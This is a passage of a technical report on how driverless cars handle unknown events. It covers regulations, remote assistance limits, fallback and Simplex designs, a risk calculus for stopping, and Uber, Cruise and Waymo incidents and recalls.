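| Share of time in which a car received assistance | at most about 2.3% (calculated) | 2% to 4% |

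If each Waymo worker helps one car at a time, 70 workers can help at most 70 of the company's 3,000 cars at once, or 2.3%. The average share must be lower, because workers are not busy every second. The limit would be a higher percentage of the cars on the road, because some of the fleet is always charging or parked. Cruise's figures imply that its workers spent between 30% and 80% of their time assisting cars.

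The difference does not prove that Waymo's cars needed less help. The companies may use different definitions of assistance and of who provides it, and their cars drove in different places more than two years apart. The share also does not show how often a car needed help to avoid danger, because a worker may only have confirmed what the car was about to do anyway.

Averages also don't show sudden peaks in demand. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 workers can handle 140 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars send a request at the same moment, the last one waits about seven minutes. A single event can cause such a peak, as the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 did for Waymo. Such an event could also disrupt the mobile network and cut the cars off from the workers.

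A remote worker can also give a wrong answer, especially if the camera images don't show an approaching car or an officer's gesture. The ADS can reject an answer that contradicts its sensors, but if it requested help because it could not interpret the scene, it may not detect the mistake. The British paper suggests that regulators consider new requirements for what an ADS must do when expected remote support does not arrive.

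### Stopping in the lane or at the side of the road

To stop in its lane, a car needs working brakes, enough steering to follow the lane and a recent picture of the road ahead. Braking at 4 m/s² from 50 km/h takes 24 m and 3.5 seconds. Stopping in lane is therefore the most suitable option when much of the system has failed. But the stopped car blocks traffic, and a driver behind may hit it. It might also stop in a tunnel, on a level crossing or in front of an ambulance.

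Pulling over avoids many of these problems, but the car needs sensors that cover the side and rear, a gap in the traffic, and a free space where it is allowed to stop. On a motorway without a hard shoulder, it may have to continue to the next exit. If it is falling back because it has judged its perception software unreliable, it would still have to rely on that software to get there.

*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* therefore argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions, so that a car can choose one that matches its remaining capabilities. China's new mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, GB 44721:2026, works in a similar way. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, a Level 3 car must be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if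 a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. A Level 4 car must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

The European Commission's regulation requires fully automated vehicles to stop in "the safest possible place", given the traffic and the road. As in Regulation No. 157, the car should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², unless there has been a severe failure. It may drive on only after it or an operator has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. A car that stopped because it could not identify an object may be unable to confirm this itself, so it may need an operator even if all its parts work.

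The new UN rules are less specific about where to stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal for official guidance on them. According to the proposal, the rules set out when a car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", their term for the minimal risk condition, but not how. The proposal's examples of how a car could do so are stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway, and driving to the nearest parking space.

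This flexibility also affects what regulators learn. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of another SAE proposal, gives the reasoning that manufacturers must report a failure to reach the condition, but not a successful stop in an unsafe place. A taxi that stops on a level crossing could therefore count as having completed its fallback.

### When the UN rules take effect

The vote in June 2026 covered two identical sets of rules under separate international agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the agreement's 62 members took part and that the vote was unanimous. The other set, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition. Thirteen countries voted for it, including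 the United States, Canada and China.

Member countries can still block Regulation No. 185. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the draft on 30 July and will consider it adopted unless more than one fifth of them, meaning at least 13 of the 62, object within six months. Otherwise, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. In June, UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month, which does not match the notification.

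The global technical regulation doesn't bind US manufacturers unless the United States adopts it through its own procedures. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, concludes that the United States will almost certainly not adopt it, though the rules may still influence what US regulators consider good evidence. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, is instead updating its voluntary guidance. It is considering remote assistance, among other topics, and plans to accept comments until July 2027.

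### Declared limits or any event on the road

A rule may require the car to detect when it is crossing a declared limit, such as a minimum visibility. It may also require the car to handle events that aren't on any list. The table compares the main texts on these two points.

| Text | Crossing a declared limit | An event that nobody listed |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | The car must request a takeover | The duty covers all situations that need a takeover, but the manufacturer declares the types |
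| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The car must detect and anticipate the exit, then stop | The list of relevant events is open-ended, but emergency duties cover only foreseeable scenarios |
| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | The car must aim to stop in a safe location | The car must respond to any object or event relevant to the driving task |
| California's rules | The car must be incapable of driving itself in areas outside its ODD | Officials can order cars to avoid an emergency area |

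Regulation No. 157 comes close to covering unlisted events because it requires the car to recognise every situation in which the driver has to take over. But the manufacturer declares which types of situation these are. The regulation also defines an unplanned event as one that is unknown in advance but very likely to happen, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a lorry. The mattress fits this definition well, but a lorry carrying traffic lights does not.

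The European Commission's regulation is most specific about declared limits. The ADS must recognise conditions including rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings and the type of road. It must also anticipate leaving the ODD and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre at the boundary. A separate clause requires it to respond appropriately to relevant objects and events within the ODD, including but not limited to debris, lost cargo, accidents, roadworks and police officers.

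In its rules for emergencies, the regulation counts unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability as critical scenarios, but the car only has to handle those that are "reasonably foreseeable". Engineers have to judge what is foreseeable in advance, though an approval authority may find it easy to call an event foreseeable once an accident has happened. These clauses don't require the car to label an input unknown, so a car that detects the mattress with lidar and brakes has met the requirement, even if no network recognised anything unusual.

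The draft UN rules, as quoted by Sidley, require the car to detect and respond to objects and events relevant to the driving task. This could cover an event nobody has thought of, provided it affects the driving, but it leaves open what counts as relevant. When the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of other road users, some experts questioned whether cars would then have to respond to insects, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and the experts postponed the question.

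Such a broad duty is also hard to test. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car manufacturers in the United States, supported the UN rules overall but objected to several requirements. One requires the ADS to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, but the draft gives no measurable baseline for this. The Alliance prefers objective criteria based on scenarios. These would be easier to check, but somebody would have to write the scenarios, so the tests would again consist of listed events.

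The UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring cars in use than on fixed pass/fail tests. An authority could ask for evidence of how the car responds to unfamiliar objects, and an incident can reveal an event missing from the safety case. So how strictly the duty applies to unlisted events will depend on how authorities assess that evidence.

California's rules rely partly on people to handle unknown events. They already required manufacturers to describe how their cars react outside the ODD. The rules adopted in April 2026 also require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and they allow officials to send an electronic order that keeps cars out of an emergency area. A car might not recognise an event such as a gas leak, but it can check its map for the closed area. This doesn't help a car that arrives before officials have learned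 of the event and sent the order.

### What the technical standards add

Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. They leave most of the work to the developer and don't prescribe what the car must detect. ISO 21448 requires developers to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, provide evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and continue monitoring after the cars go on sale.

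UL 4600, a US standard for driverless vehicles first published in 2020, requires the developer to argue in the safety case that the car responds acceptably when it leaves its ODD, and to address the possibility that the list of hazards is incomplete. The developer also has to define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. For the taxi, one indicator could be the number of solid objects per 1,000 km that lidar detects but no network can classify. If the safety case is based on a rate of two and the fleet records ten, the developer needs to revise the argument, even without a collision.

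ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the learned components. Developers have to specify the inputs a model should handle, show that the training and test data represent them, and analyse how the model's errors could cause harm. Possible safeguards include detecting unfamiliar inputs, adding a second sensor, or using a different algorithm. A developer could therefore follow all three standards without installing an out-of-distribution detector, but would need other evidence that the car responds safely to things its models have never learned.

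## How should a known or unknown label change the response?

When a van cuts in ahead of the taxi, the taxi can brake until the gap is large enough again, a response its developer has tested. This works because the software can predict fairly well how vans move. It has no tested response to the mattress, and its predictions about the mattress may be wrong. The label therefore indicates how far the planner should rely on the learned models. After an "unknown" label, the response should depend on their predictions as little as possible. For example, the taxi could brake because its lidar measures something solid in the lane, without waiting for a network to identify it.

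Stopping can still be the wrong response under this principle. Even stopping in the lane requires some working perception, and a level crossing is a bad place to stop. Pulling over can also cause further harm, as in the 2023 Cruise crash, when the car dragged a pedestrian.

Many unknown events are also harmless. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) accept that a car may slow down in an unknown situation but insist that it should never crash. A developer therefore has to weigh the risk of continuing against the risk of the fallback.

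### When stopping is worth the risk

Haider and colleagues define risk as the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. Let p be the probability that the event is beyond the system, H the harm of continuing if it is, and S the harm of stopping. The car should stop when

pH > S

or, put differently, when p is greater than S/H. Suppose H is 100. On a freeway lane, where another driver could hit the stopped car at full speed, S might be 5, so the car should stop once p exceeds 5%. On a quiet street, S might be only 0.5, and the switch comes at 0.5%.

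These numbers are illustrative, and only the ratio between them matters. A developer would also use a lower H for the quiet street, because a low-speed collision does less damage. With an H of 20, the switch there would be at 2.5%.

Engineers have to estimate p from how likely a detector's flag is to be correct and how often the car mishandles unknown events, because the detector's OOD score doesn't measure p. When one frame in 100 was unknown, 16% of the flags from the detector described earlier were correct. If the car mishandles a quarter of unknown events, p is 4%, so the car should stop on the quiet street but not on the freeway. If only one frame in 100,000 is unknown, p falls to about 0.005%, and a single flag doesn't justify stopping on either road.

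The share of unknown events that the car mishandles is hard to estimate. In experiments with software that learns by trial and error, Haider and colleagues found it difficult to distinguish harmless unknown events from potentially unsafe ones.

The rule also assumes that stopping does the same harm whether or not the car could have handled the event. If it does a different amount of harm, U, when the event is beyond the system, the car should stop when

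pH > (1 − p)S + pU

If the taxi meets an unfamiliar warning signal while crossing a railway line, U may be greater than H, in which case no value of p justifies stopping on the tracks.

### Slowing down as a middle option

Slowing down does less harm than stopping if the flag is false, and it reduces the harm if the event really is beyond the system. Suppose it lowers H from 100 to 40 and itself costs 0.5 on the freeway and 0.1 on the quiet street. The expected harm on the freeway is then 100p for continuing, 0.5 + 40p for slowing down and 5 for stopping. The car should choose whichever is lowest:

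| Response | Freeway lane | Quiet street |
|---|---|---|
| Continue normally | p below 0.8% | p below 0.17% |
| Slow down | p from 0.8% to 11% | p from 0.17% to 1% |
| Stop | p above 11% | p above 1% |

When p is 4%, a car on the freeway that can only continue or stop should continue, with an expected harm of 4. If it can also slow down, doing so reduces the expected harm to 2.1. This third option also makes it less important to estimate p exactly, because slowing down by mistake is usually less harmful than continuing when the car should have stopped, or the reverse.

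### A simple controller behind a complex one

The software that carries out the fallback should not have the same weaknesses as the software it replaces. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems, achieves this by combining a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can verify. A monitor decides which one is in control. Engineers don't have to prove that the complex controller is safe if they can show that the monitor switches in time and that the simple controller can recover from any state in which it takes over.

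*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a neural network that balances an upright pendulum. A monitor calculates an instability index from the pendulum's angles and speeds. The index is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the simple controller can recover it. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, it drifted towards instability under the network's control, and the monitor switched to the simple controller, which rebalanced it. The monitor also checks that the network delivers its commands on time.

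Nesti and colleagues note that a monitor should check the predicted next state, because a single bad command could take a system from a safe state to one it cannot recover from. They left this check out because their estimate of the safe region was cautious and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

A pendulum's equations describe almost everything that matters to it, but a car's speed and position give no hint of a mattress. Perception Simplex, an earlier adaptation for cars, therefore adds a simple lidar detector with known geometric limits. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

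y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the detection algorithm. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 m, the guarantee covers a mattress 0.3 m high up to a distance of 20 m. If the taxi reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s², it can then drive at no more than 39 km/h. For obstacles at least 1 m high, the guarantee reaches 90 m and allows about 90 km/h. So the developer has to decide how small an obstacle the guarantee should cover.

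When this detector finds a critical obstacle that the learned software missed, its only response is a full stop. It also treats everything in its field of view as critical, which causes needless braking. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, made the design less cautious in two ways. The safety layer can send the obstacle's position to the learned planner and ask for a new plan, and it overrides the planner only if the new plan is also unsafe. It can also use the learned software's lane detection to choose among three responses:

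- If the obstacle is in the car's own lane, the safety layer brakes.
- If it is in an adjacent lane, the safety layer releases the accelerator.
- If it is further away to the side, the safety layer ignores it.

Safety engineers normally avoid feeding a learned model's output into a verified layer, because an error in that output could disable the protection. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee against missed obstacles still holds if lane detection works and doesn't depend on obstacle detection. If lane detection and obstacle detection are both faulty, the protection is weaker. Suppose each fault has a 50% chance of spreading to whatever depends on it. The probability of an unsafe result is then 75% with no safety layer, 50% with Perception Simplex and 62.5% with the new design.

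This is a drawback for unknown events, since fog or confusing roadworks can disturb lane and obstacle detection at the same time. The proof also assumes that all sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car, so it does not cover a deer running into the road. The main tests took place in a simulator, in clear daylight on roads without traffic.

### Keeping a fallback within reach

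A simple controller is useless if the car has already reached a place where it cannot stop safely. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, therefore make the planner keep a fallback available at all times. MPC stands for model predictive control, in which a planner repeatedly calculates a short path ahead, carries out the first step and calculates again. Their version works as follows:

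1. Engineers define recovery sets, which are states where the vehicle stays safe without the perception that may fail. For a drone, this could be standing on the ground in an empty field.
2. At each step, the planner calculates a normal plan and a fallback plan that ends in a recovery set. The fallback plan uses only measurements that remain reliable, such as speed.
3. Both plans must begin with the same command, which the vehicle carries out.
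4. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the vehicle follows the rest of the fallback plan.

Because the plans share their first command, following that command never rules out the fallback. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a strip of ground, such as a busy road, where landing was unsafe. It slowed down and kept a landing site on the near side within reach until it found a plan that would take it to the far side. A drone that looked for a fallback only after its vision failed came down on the unsafe strip. The taxi could apply the same rule to a level crossing by waiting until there is room for it on the other side.

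The researchers also tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. They had trained its vision network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more. With an accepted risk of 10% per run, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs that the monitor stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

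Their guarantee needs recorded failures. If n calibration runs contain a perception failure, the chance of missing a new one is at most

δ + 1/(n + 1)

where δ is a limit that the engineers choose. To keep the total at 10%, they need at least 10 failures, and for 1% they need at least 100. As with CODiT's guarantee, the new failures must also come from the same source as the recorded ones. A runway is also a simpler place to stop than a freeway, because no one is driving close behind.

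### A fast alarm and a slower judgement

An unusual object can raise an alarm even if it doesn't matter. A language model can assess whether it matters, but often too slowly for a moving car. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes AESOP, a method that runs a slow model only after a fast one has raised the alarm. The fast model turns a description of the scene into a feature vector and compares it with stored vectors from ordinary operation. If the vector differs too much from them, the slower, larger language model determines whether to continue or which fallback to use.

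Meanwhile, the planner keeps several fallbacks possible by making their plans identical until the latest time the larger model's answer should arrive. This usually slows the vehicle down. If the model classifies the anomaly as harmless, the vehicle resumes its normal task.

The researchers tested this in 500 simulated drone flights and counted how often the drone reached the recovery area that the language model chose. AESOP succeeded every time. The 2023 planner, which did not allow for the model's delay, succeeded in 23% of flights, and a planner that looked for a fallback only after the alarm succeeded in 15%.

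In a simulation like this one, the researchers assumed an answer takes at most 1.5 seconds. The table shows the average times they measured with a computer built for onboard use, and how far a car travels in that time at 65 mph (105 km/h).

| Model | Task | Average time | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet, on board | Raise the alarm | 0.03 s | 0.8 m |
| Mistral, on board | Raise the alarm | 0.32 s | 9 m |
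| GPT-3.5, over a network | Judge the anomaly | 3.1 s | 90 m |
| GPT-4, over a network | Judge the anomaly | 18.9 s | 549 m |

With either of the two larger models, the planner would have to keep its options available for longer than in the simulation. Newer models may respond faster, but a developer still has to plan for the slowest response.

On simulated driving scenes, the fast detector with Mistral found 95% of the anomalies with a 5% false alarm rate, but the simulator gave it correct scene descriptions. A version that worked directly on camera images found 86% at the same false alarm rate. When the stored images came only from other routes, this version's false alarm rate rose to 57% because it flagged new streets as well as strange events.

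Later methods try to finish the slow part before the alarm. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) use a vision-language model during normal operation to look for places where the vehicle could stop, such as an empty road shoulder. Another model lists general dangers in advance, for example "near human". After an alarm, fast software compares the surroundings with this list and plans a path to one of the stored places.

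Ganai and colleagues tested the comparison step on artificial descriptions of driving scenes. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe descriptions and the accuracy on dangerous ones. The best of the three models they tried for the fast comparison reached 0.90, but another reached only 0.78. Two OpenAI models that judged each description on the spot, o4-mini and GPT-4o, reached 0.86 and 0.61. The stored places also go out of date quickly at speed, since a car travelling at 65 mph passes a shoulder 50 m ahead in less than two seconds.

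The slow model may also fail to answer. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* leaves the response to a timeout for future work. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) proposes that a ship hold its position and alert a remote operations centre if the vision-language model takes too long or gives an invalid answer. A car on a freeway cannot safely hold its position, so its default might be to keep slowing down and move towards the shoulder.

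Recent driving systems similarly use a light, fast model for routine driving and a slower one for complex scenes, according to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026). Some systems start the extra reasoning when the model is uncertain or when its candidate plans conflict.

### How long the car can wait for confirmation

A car can avoid some needless fallbacks by waiting for more evidence. But *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots that use vision-language-action models, warns that the time spent on a diagnosis may cause the collision it is meant to prevent. At 65 mph, a car travels 14.5 m during each half second of confirmation. If braking at 6 m/s² would have stopped it just short of an obstacle, braking half a second later means it hits the obstacle at about 30 mph.

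The longest time the car can wait is

t = d/v − v/(2a)

where d is the distance at which it first detects the obstacle, v its speed and a its deceleration. For an obstacle 100 m ahead and braking at 6 m/s², this gives 1.0 second at 65 mph and 6.0 seconds at 50 km/h. The time has to cover the brakes' response as well as the confirmation. A fixed rule such as "wait for five flags in a row" therefore makes little sense, and the required amount of evidence should depend on speed and distance.

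The car can also start braking gently while it waits for confirmation. If it brakes at 2 m/s² during that half second, its total stopping distance from 65 mph is 80 m instead of 85 m, which recovers about a third of the distance lost by waiting. If the alarm is false, the car has slowed by less than 4 km/h. Gentle braking is only suitable if the driver behind has enough room.

An earlier warning would help more than a faster confirmation. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, trained a predictor on recordings of disengagements, when a person had to take over from the driving system. It predicted over 86% of them seven seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate below 15%. A car at 65 mph travels just over 200 m in that time. But if the predictor made one judgement per second, a rate close to 15% would mean almost nine false alarms a minute. That is too many if the car stops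 for each one, but perhaps acceptable if it only keeps a larger gap. The predictor was also trained on past failures, so it may miss new kinds.

### When to return to normal driving

If the car used the same threshold to enter and leave a fallback, small changes in its estimate could make it switch back and forth. Suppose the taxi enters a fallback when p exceeds 1%, and successive estimates are 0.8%, 1.1%, 0.9%, 1.2%, 0.7% and 1.1%. With one threshold, the taxi switches five times and alternately brakes and accelerates, which could confuse the driver behind. If it returned to normal driving only when p fell below 0.2%, it would enter the fallback once and stay there for the rest of these estimates.

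Engineers call this use of separate thresholds hysteresis. Nesti and colleagues applied it to the pendulum. The simple controller takes over when the instability index reaches 1, and the neural network regains control only when the index falls below 0.1. They also mention blending, in which the system mixes both controllers' commands instead of switching abruptly.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a system that switches back when it is "safe and stable". This is harder to establish for a car than for a pendulum, because the fallback can lower the OOD score. For instance, a slower car records sharper images, so its score may fall even though the road is just as unfamiliar. If the car then speeds up, the score rises again. Requiring a low score for several seconds doesn't fully solve this, so the car should also check whether the cause has gone. It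 can measure visibility after fog, or confirm that it has passed the mattress.

The 2023 planner by Sinha and colleagues avoids the problem by never returning to normal operation after an alarm. That is reasonable for an aircraft on a runway, but a self-driving taxi would then need a person's help after every false alarm.

### Matching the response to the label

Hodge and colleagues recommend planning the response to each monitor alert before deployment, including what to do immediately, how to assess the alert's impact and how to fix its cause. The table shows how a developer could do this for the taxi. If a collision is imminent, the taxi should brake or steer clear immediately, whether the event is labelled known or unknown.

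| Label | Example | First response | If the problem continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known hazard | A van cuts in | Use the tested manoeuvre | Keep a larger gap |
| Near a declared limit | Visibility falls towards 100 m | Slow down or change the route | Stop in a safe place before crossing the limit |
| Faulty sensor | A side camera is dirty | Rely less on that camera and avoid lane changes | Pull over if the other sensors allow it |
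| Likely error in a familiar scene | A pedestrian disappears between two frames | Assume that she is still there | Slow down until another sensor confirms that the path is clear |
| Unfamiliar image | Strange light affects the whole scene | Slow down and compare the camera with lidar and radar | Leave the road at the next safe place |
| Unknown object in the path | A mattress lies in the lane | Brake as for a solid obstacle | Stop, then ask a remote worker about a way round |
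| Unknown object beside the path | A fancy-dress parade passes behind barriers | Leave more room | Continue, but watch for movement into the lane |
| Unfamiliar combination | A lorry carries traffic lights | Increase the gap and keep several plans possible | Follow the slower model's judgement, or the default if it does not answer |

Some of these responses already have experimental support. Kuhn, for example, predicted each sensor's reliability and gave less weight to those likely to fail, which improved an object detection network's performance by 4.6%. But a detector that scores whole images cannot distinguish several of these rows, so a developer who wants graded responses needs several kinds of monitor.

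A binary label would be simpler. To compare the two, suppose monitors on a freeway can correctly sort 1,000 unusual events by how dangerous they are. The table uses the same illustrative costs as before.

| Events | p | Harm per event: continue | Harm per event: slow down | Harm per event: stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.54 | 5 |
| 90 | 3% | 3 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 10 | 50% | 50 | 20.5 | 5 |

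With a binary label, the best policy is to stop for the 10 most dangerous events and continue for the rest, which gives a total harm of 410. A label with three grades also lets the car slow down for the 90 events in the middle, which reduces the total to 293. If the monitors mistake the 10 most dangerous events for events in the middle, the total rises to 448 with three grades and to 860 with a binary label, because the car with the binary label then continues every time.

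Graded labels need more testing than binary ones. With eight labels and four types of road, the developer must check 32 combinations, compared with eight for a binary label. The developer must also test what happens when the label changes halfway through a manoeuvre. A binary override is easier to verify, so it makes sense to keep one for imminent collisions and use graded labels when the car still has time to choose.

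## What has happened when driverless cars met unexpected events on public roads?

A driverless car may handle an unexpected event badly because it failed to detect the event, chose an unsuitable response, or waited for help that nobody was free to give. Crash investigations and recall filings sometimes show which of these happened.

### Two earlier crashes

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. At about 44 mph (71 km/h), a car covers 110 m in that time and needs about 42 m to stop, assuming a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s².

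The software classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". Each time the class changed, it discarded her earlier positions and so lost track of where she was heading. It also treated objects in the class "other" as stationary, so an "unknown" label made this car less cautious. The software detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for another second, because Uber's engineers had programmed it to do so to prevent reactions to false alarms. The safety driver, whose job was to take over, was looking at her phone.

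On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. Engineers hired by Cruise's lawyers found that the software mistook the impact for a side collision. The car therefore pulled over, dragging her about 6 m. Pulling over may be reasonable after a minor side collision, so the main failure was that the software misidentified what had happened. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

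### School buses and two conflicting rules

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping or slowing down for these buses and then driving on too early. The company recalled 3,067 vehicles. A recall is a manufacturer's formal response to a safety defect, and the manufacturer reports the defect to the road safety agency NHTSA. For driverless taxis, this usually means a software update or a limit on where the cars may drive.

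Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After this change, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car moved off to clear the way.

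These cars detected the bus and began the right response, but an avoidance rule that is sensible in other situations then overrode it. School buses are common in American traffic, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would probably not have flagged one. The avoidance rule was older than the August release and had not caused this behaviour before. Repeating old tests after an update should reveal this kind of side effect.

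Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September and finished updating its cars on 17 November, eight weeks later. It links 12 traffic citations to the fault and reports no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 violations, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when the car passed the bus.

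The district also reported at least five violations after Waymo announced a fix. Some of those cars may still have been running the old software, because the update took 12 days to reach the whole fleet. But The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked. Waymo had maintained that the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

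The cases may have different causes. NHTSA opened its original investigation after a car approached a stopped bus from a side street on the bus's right. American school buses carry the stop arm on the left, so the bus may hide it from a car on that side, and the car may have had trouble detecting the signal.

### A blackout and a queue for help

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to much of San Francisco, including its traffic lights. Waymo designs its cars to stop at dark signals and take turns with other traffic. The event was therefore known in the sense that Waymo had specified a response. The company said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

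Some cars also sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. During the blackout, so many requests came in at about the same time that a backlog formed, and cars stood in the road waiting for answers.

GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times, for a total of at least 53 hours. Six of them blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and firefighters on their way to the burning substation lost several minutes clearing another. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the phone. People had to move about 60 cars by hand.

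The 7,000 crossings suggest that recognising dark signals was not the main difficulty. Requesting confirmation was a reasonable choice for a single car in doubt, but there was not enough capacity to answer many cars at once. The figures do not give a failure rate for dark signals, because a car might have stopped for several minutes and then crossed, or stopped for another reason, such as the traffic jam around it.

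Waymo said it would give its cars information about power outages so they could cross dark signals more decisively, and would adapt the confirmation checks to the size of its fleet. These changes would reduce requests during a power outage, but another citywide event could still cause a backlog.

Two long-standing critics of the industry made this point to Reuters after the blackout. Philip Koopman, who made the heavy-tail argument, said that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former NHTSA adviser, called for federal rules on remote operations, including backup for a catastrophic failure. According to GSMinfo, she has also estimated that each such delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve.

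A car that waits for help or a clear road can also run out of charge before it can drive away. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that during the July 2026 holiday celebrations, Waymo cars idled in San Francisco's gridlock until their batteries were empty and then blocked traffic for hours.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 40 mph (64 km/h). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Salado Creek swept the car away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). On 4 April, crews had already pulled another empty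 Waymo car out of high water in the same city.

In this case the car responded wrongly, because it had evidence that the road was impassable but only slowed down. Deep, fast water can carry away a slow car too. Waymo described the defect as slowing without stopping on faster roads and left the form's field for the cause blank, so readers cannot tell from the filing how deep the car estimated the water to be, how certain it was, or whether it requested help.

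The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the accident, Waymo changed its maps and added weather restrictions to keep the cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. These changes narrowed the conditions in which the cars could drive instead of changing how they reacted to water. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo was still developing the final remedy and required the company to submit an amended report. Such restrictions depend on someone predicting where the water will be. A Waymo car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, so the company paused service there.

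By October, Waymo said it had fixed the problem, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Heavy rain reached San Francisco on 18 November. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes one car that stopped in the middle of a flooded crossing and another that stood in the road and told its passenger to stay inside. Waymo stopped the service at about 11 a.m. The company said it had tracked the storm in advance and already reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

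These cars may have stopped at the water, as the car in San Antonio should have done. If so, detection worked, and the remaining problem was that they stopped where other drivers had to go round them. But a car may also have misjudged the water's depth and been disabled by it. The Machine Record lists one car as blocking a junction and another as disabled, and the videos don't show what either car's software had detected.

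Before the next storm, Waymo made the decision for its cars and suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November because forecasters expected heavy rain and flooding. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) quotes the company as writing, "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads." Suspending service means the cars don't have to assess the water, and it keeps them from adding to demand for remote help during an emergency.

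### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. Over the following year, they repeatedly drove into lanes that road crews had closed. The first three rows of the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the last two come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Entries | Circumstances |
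|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Drove past ramp closure signs into a planned work zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5 | The same, also in Phoenix |
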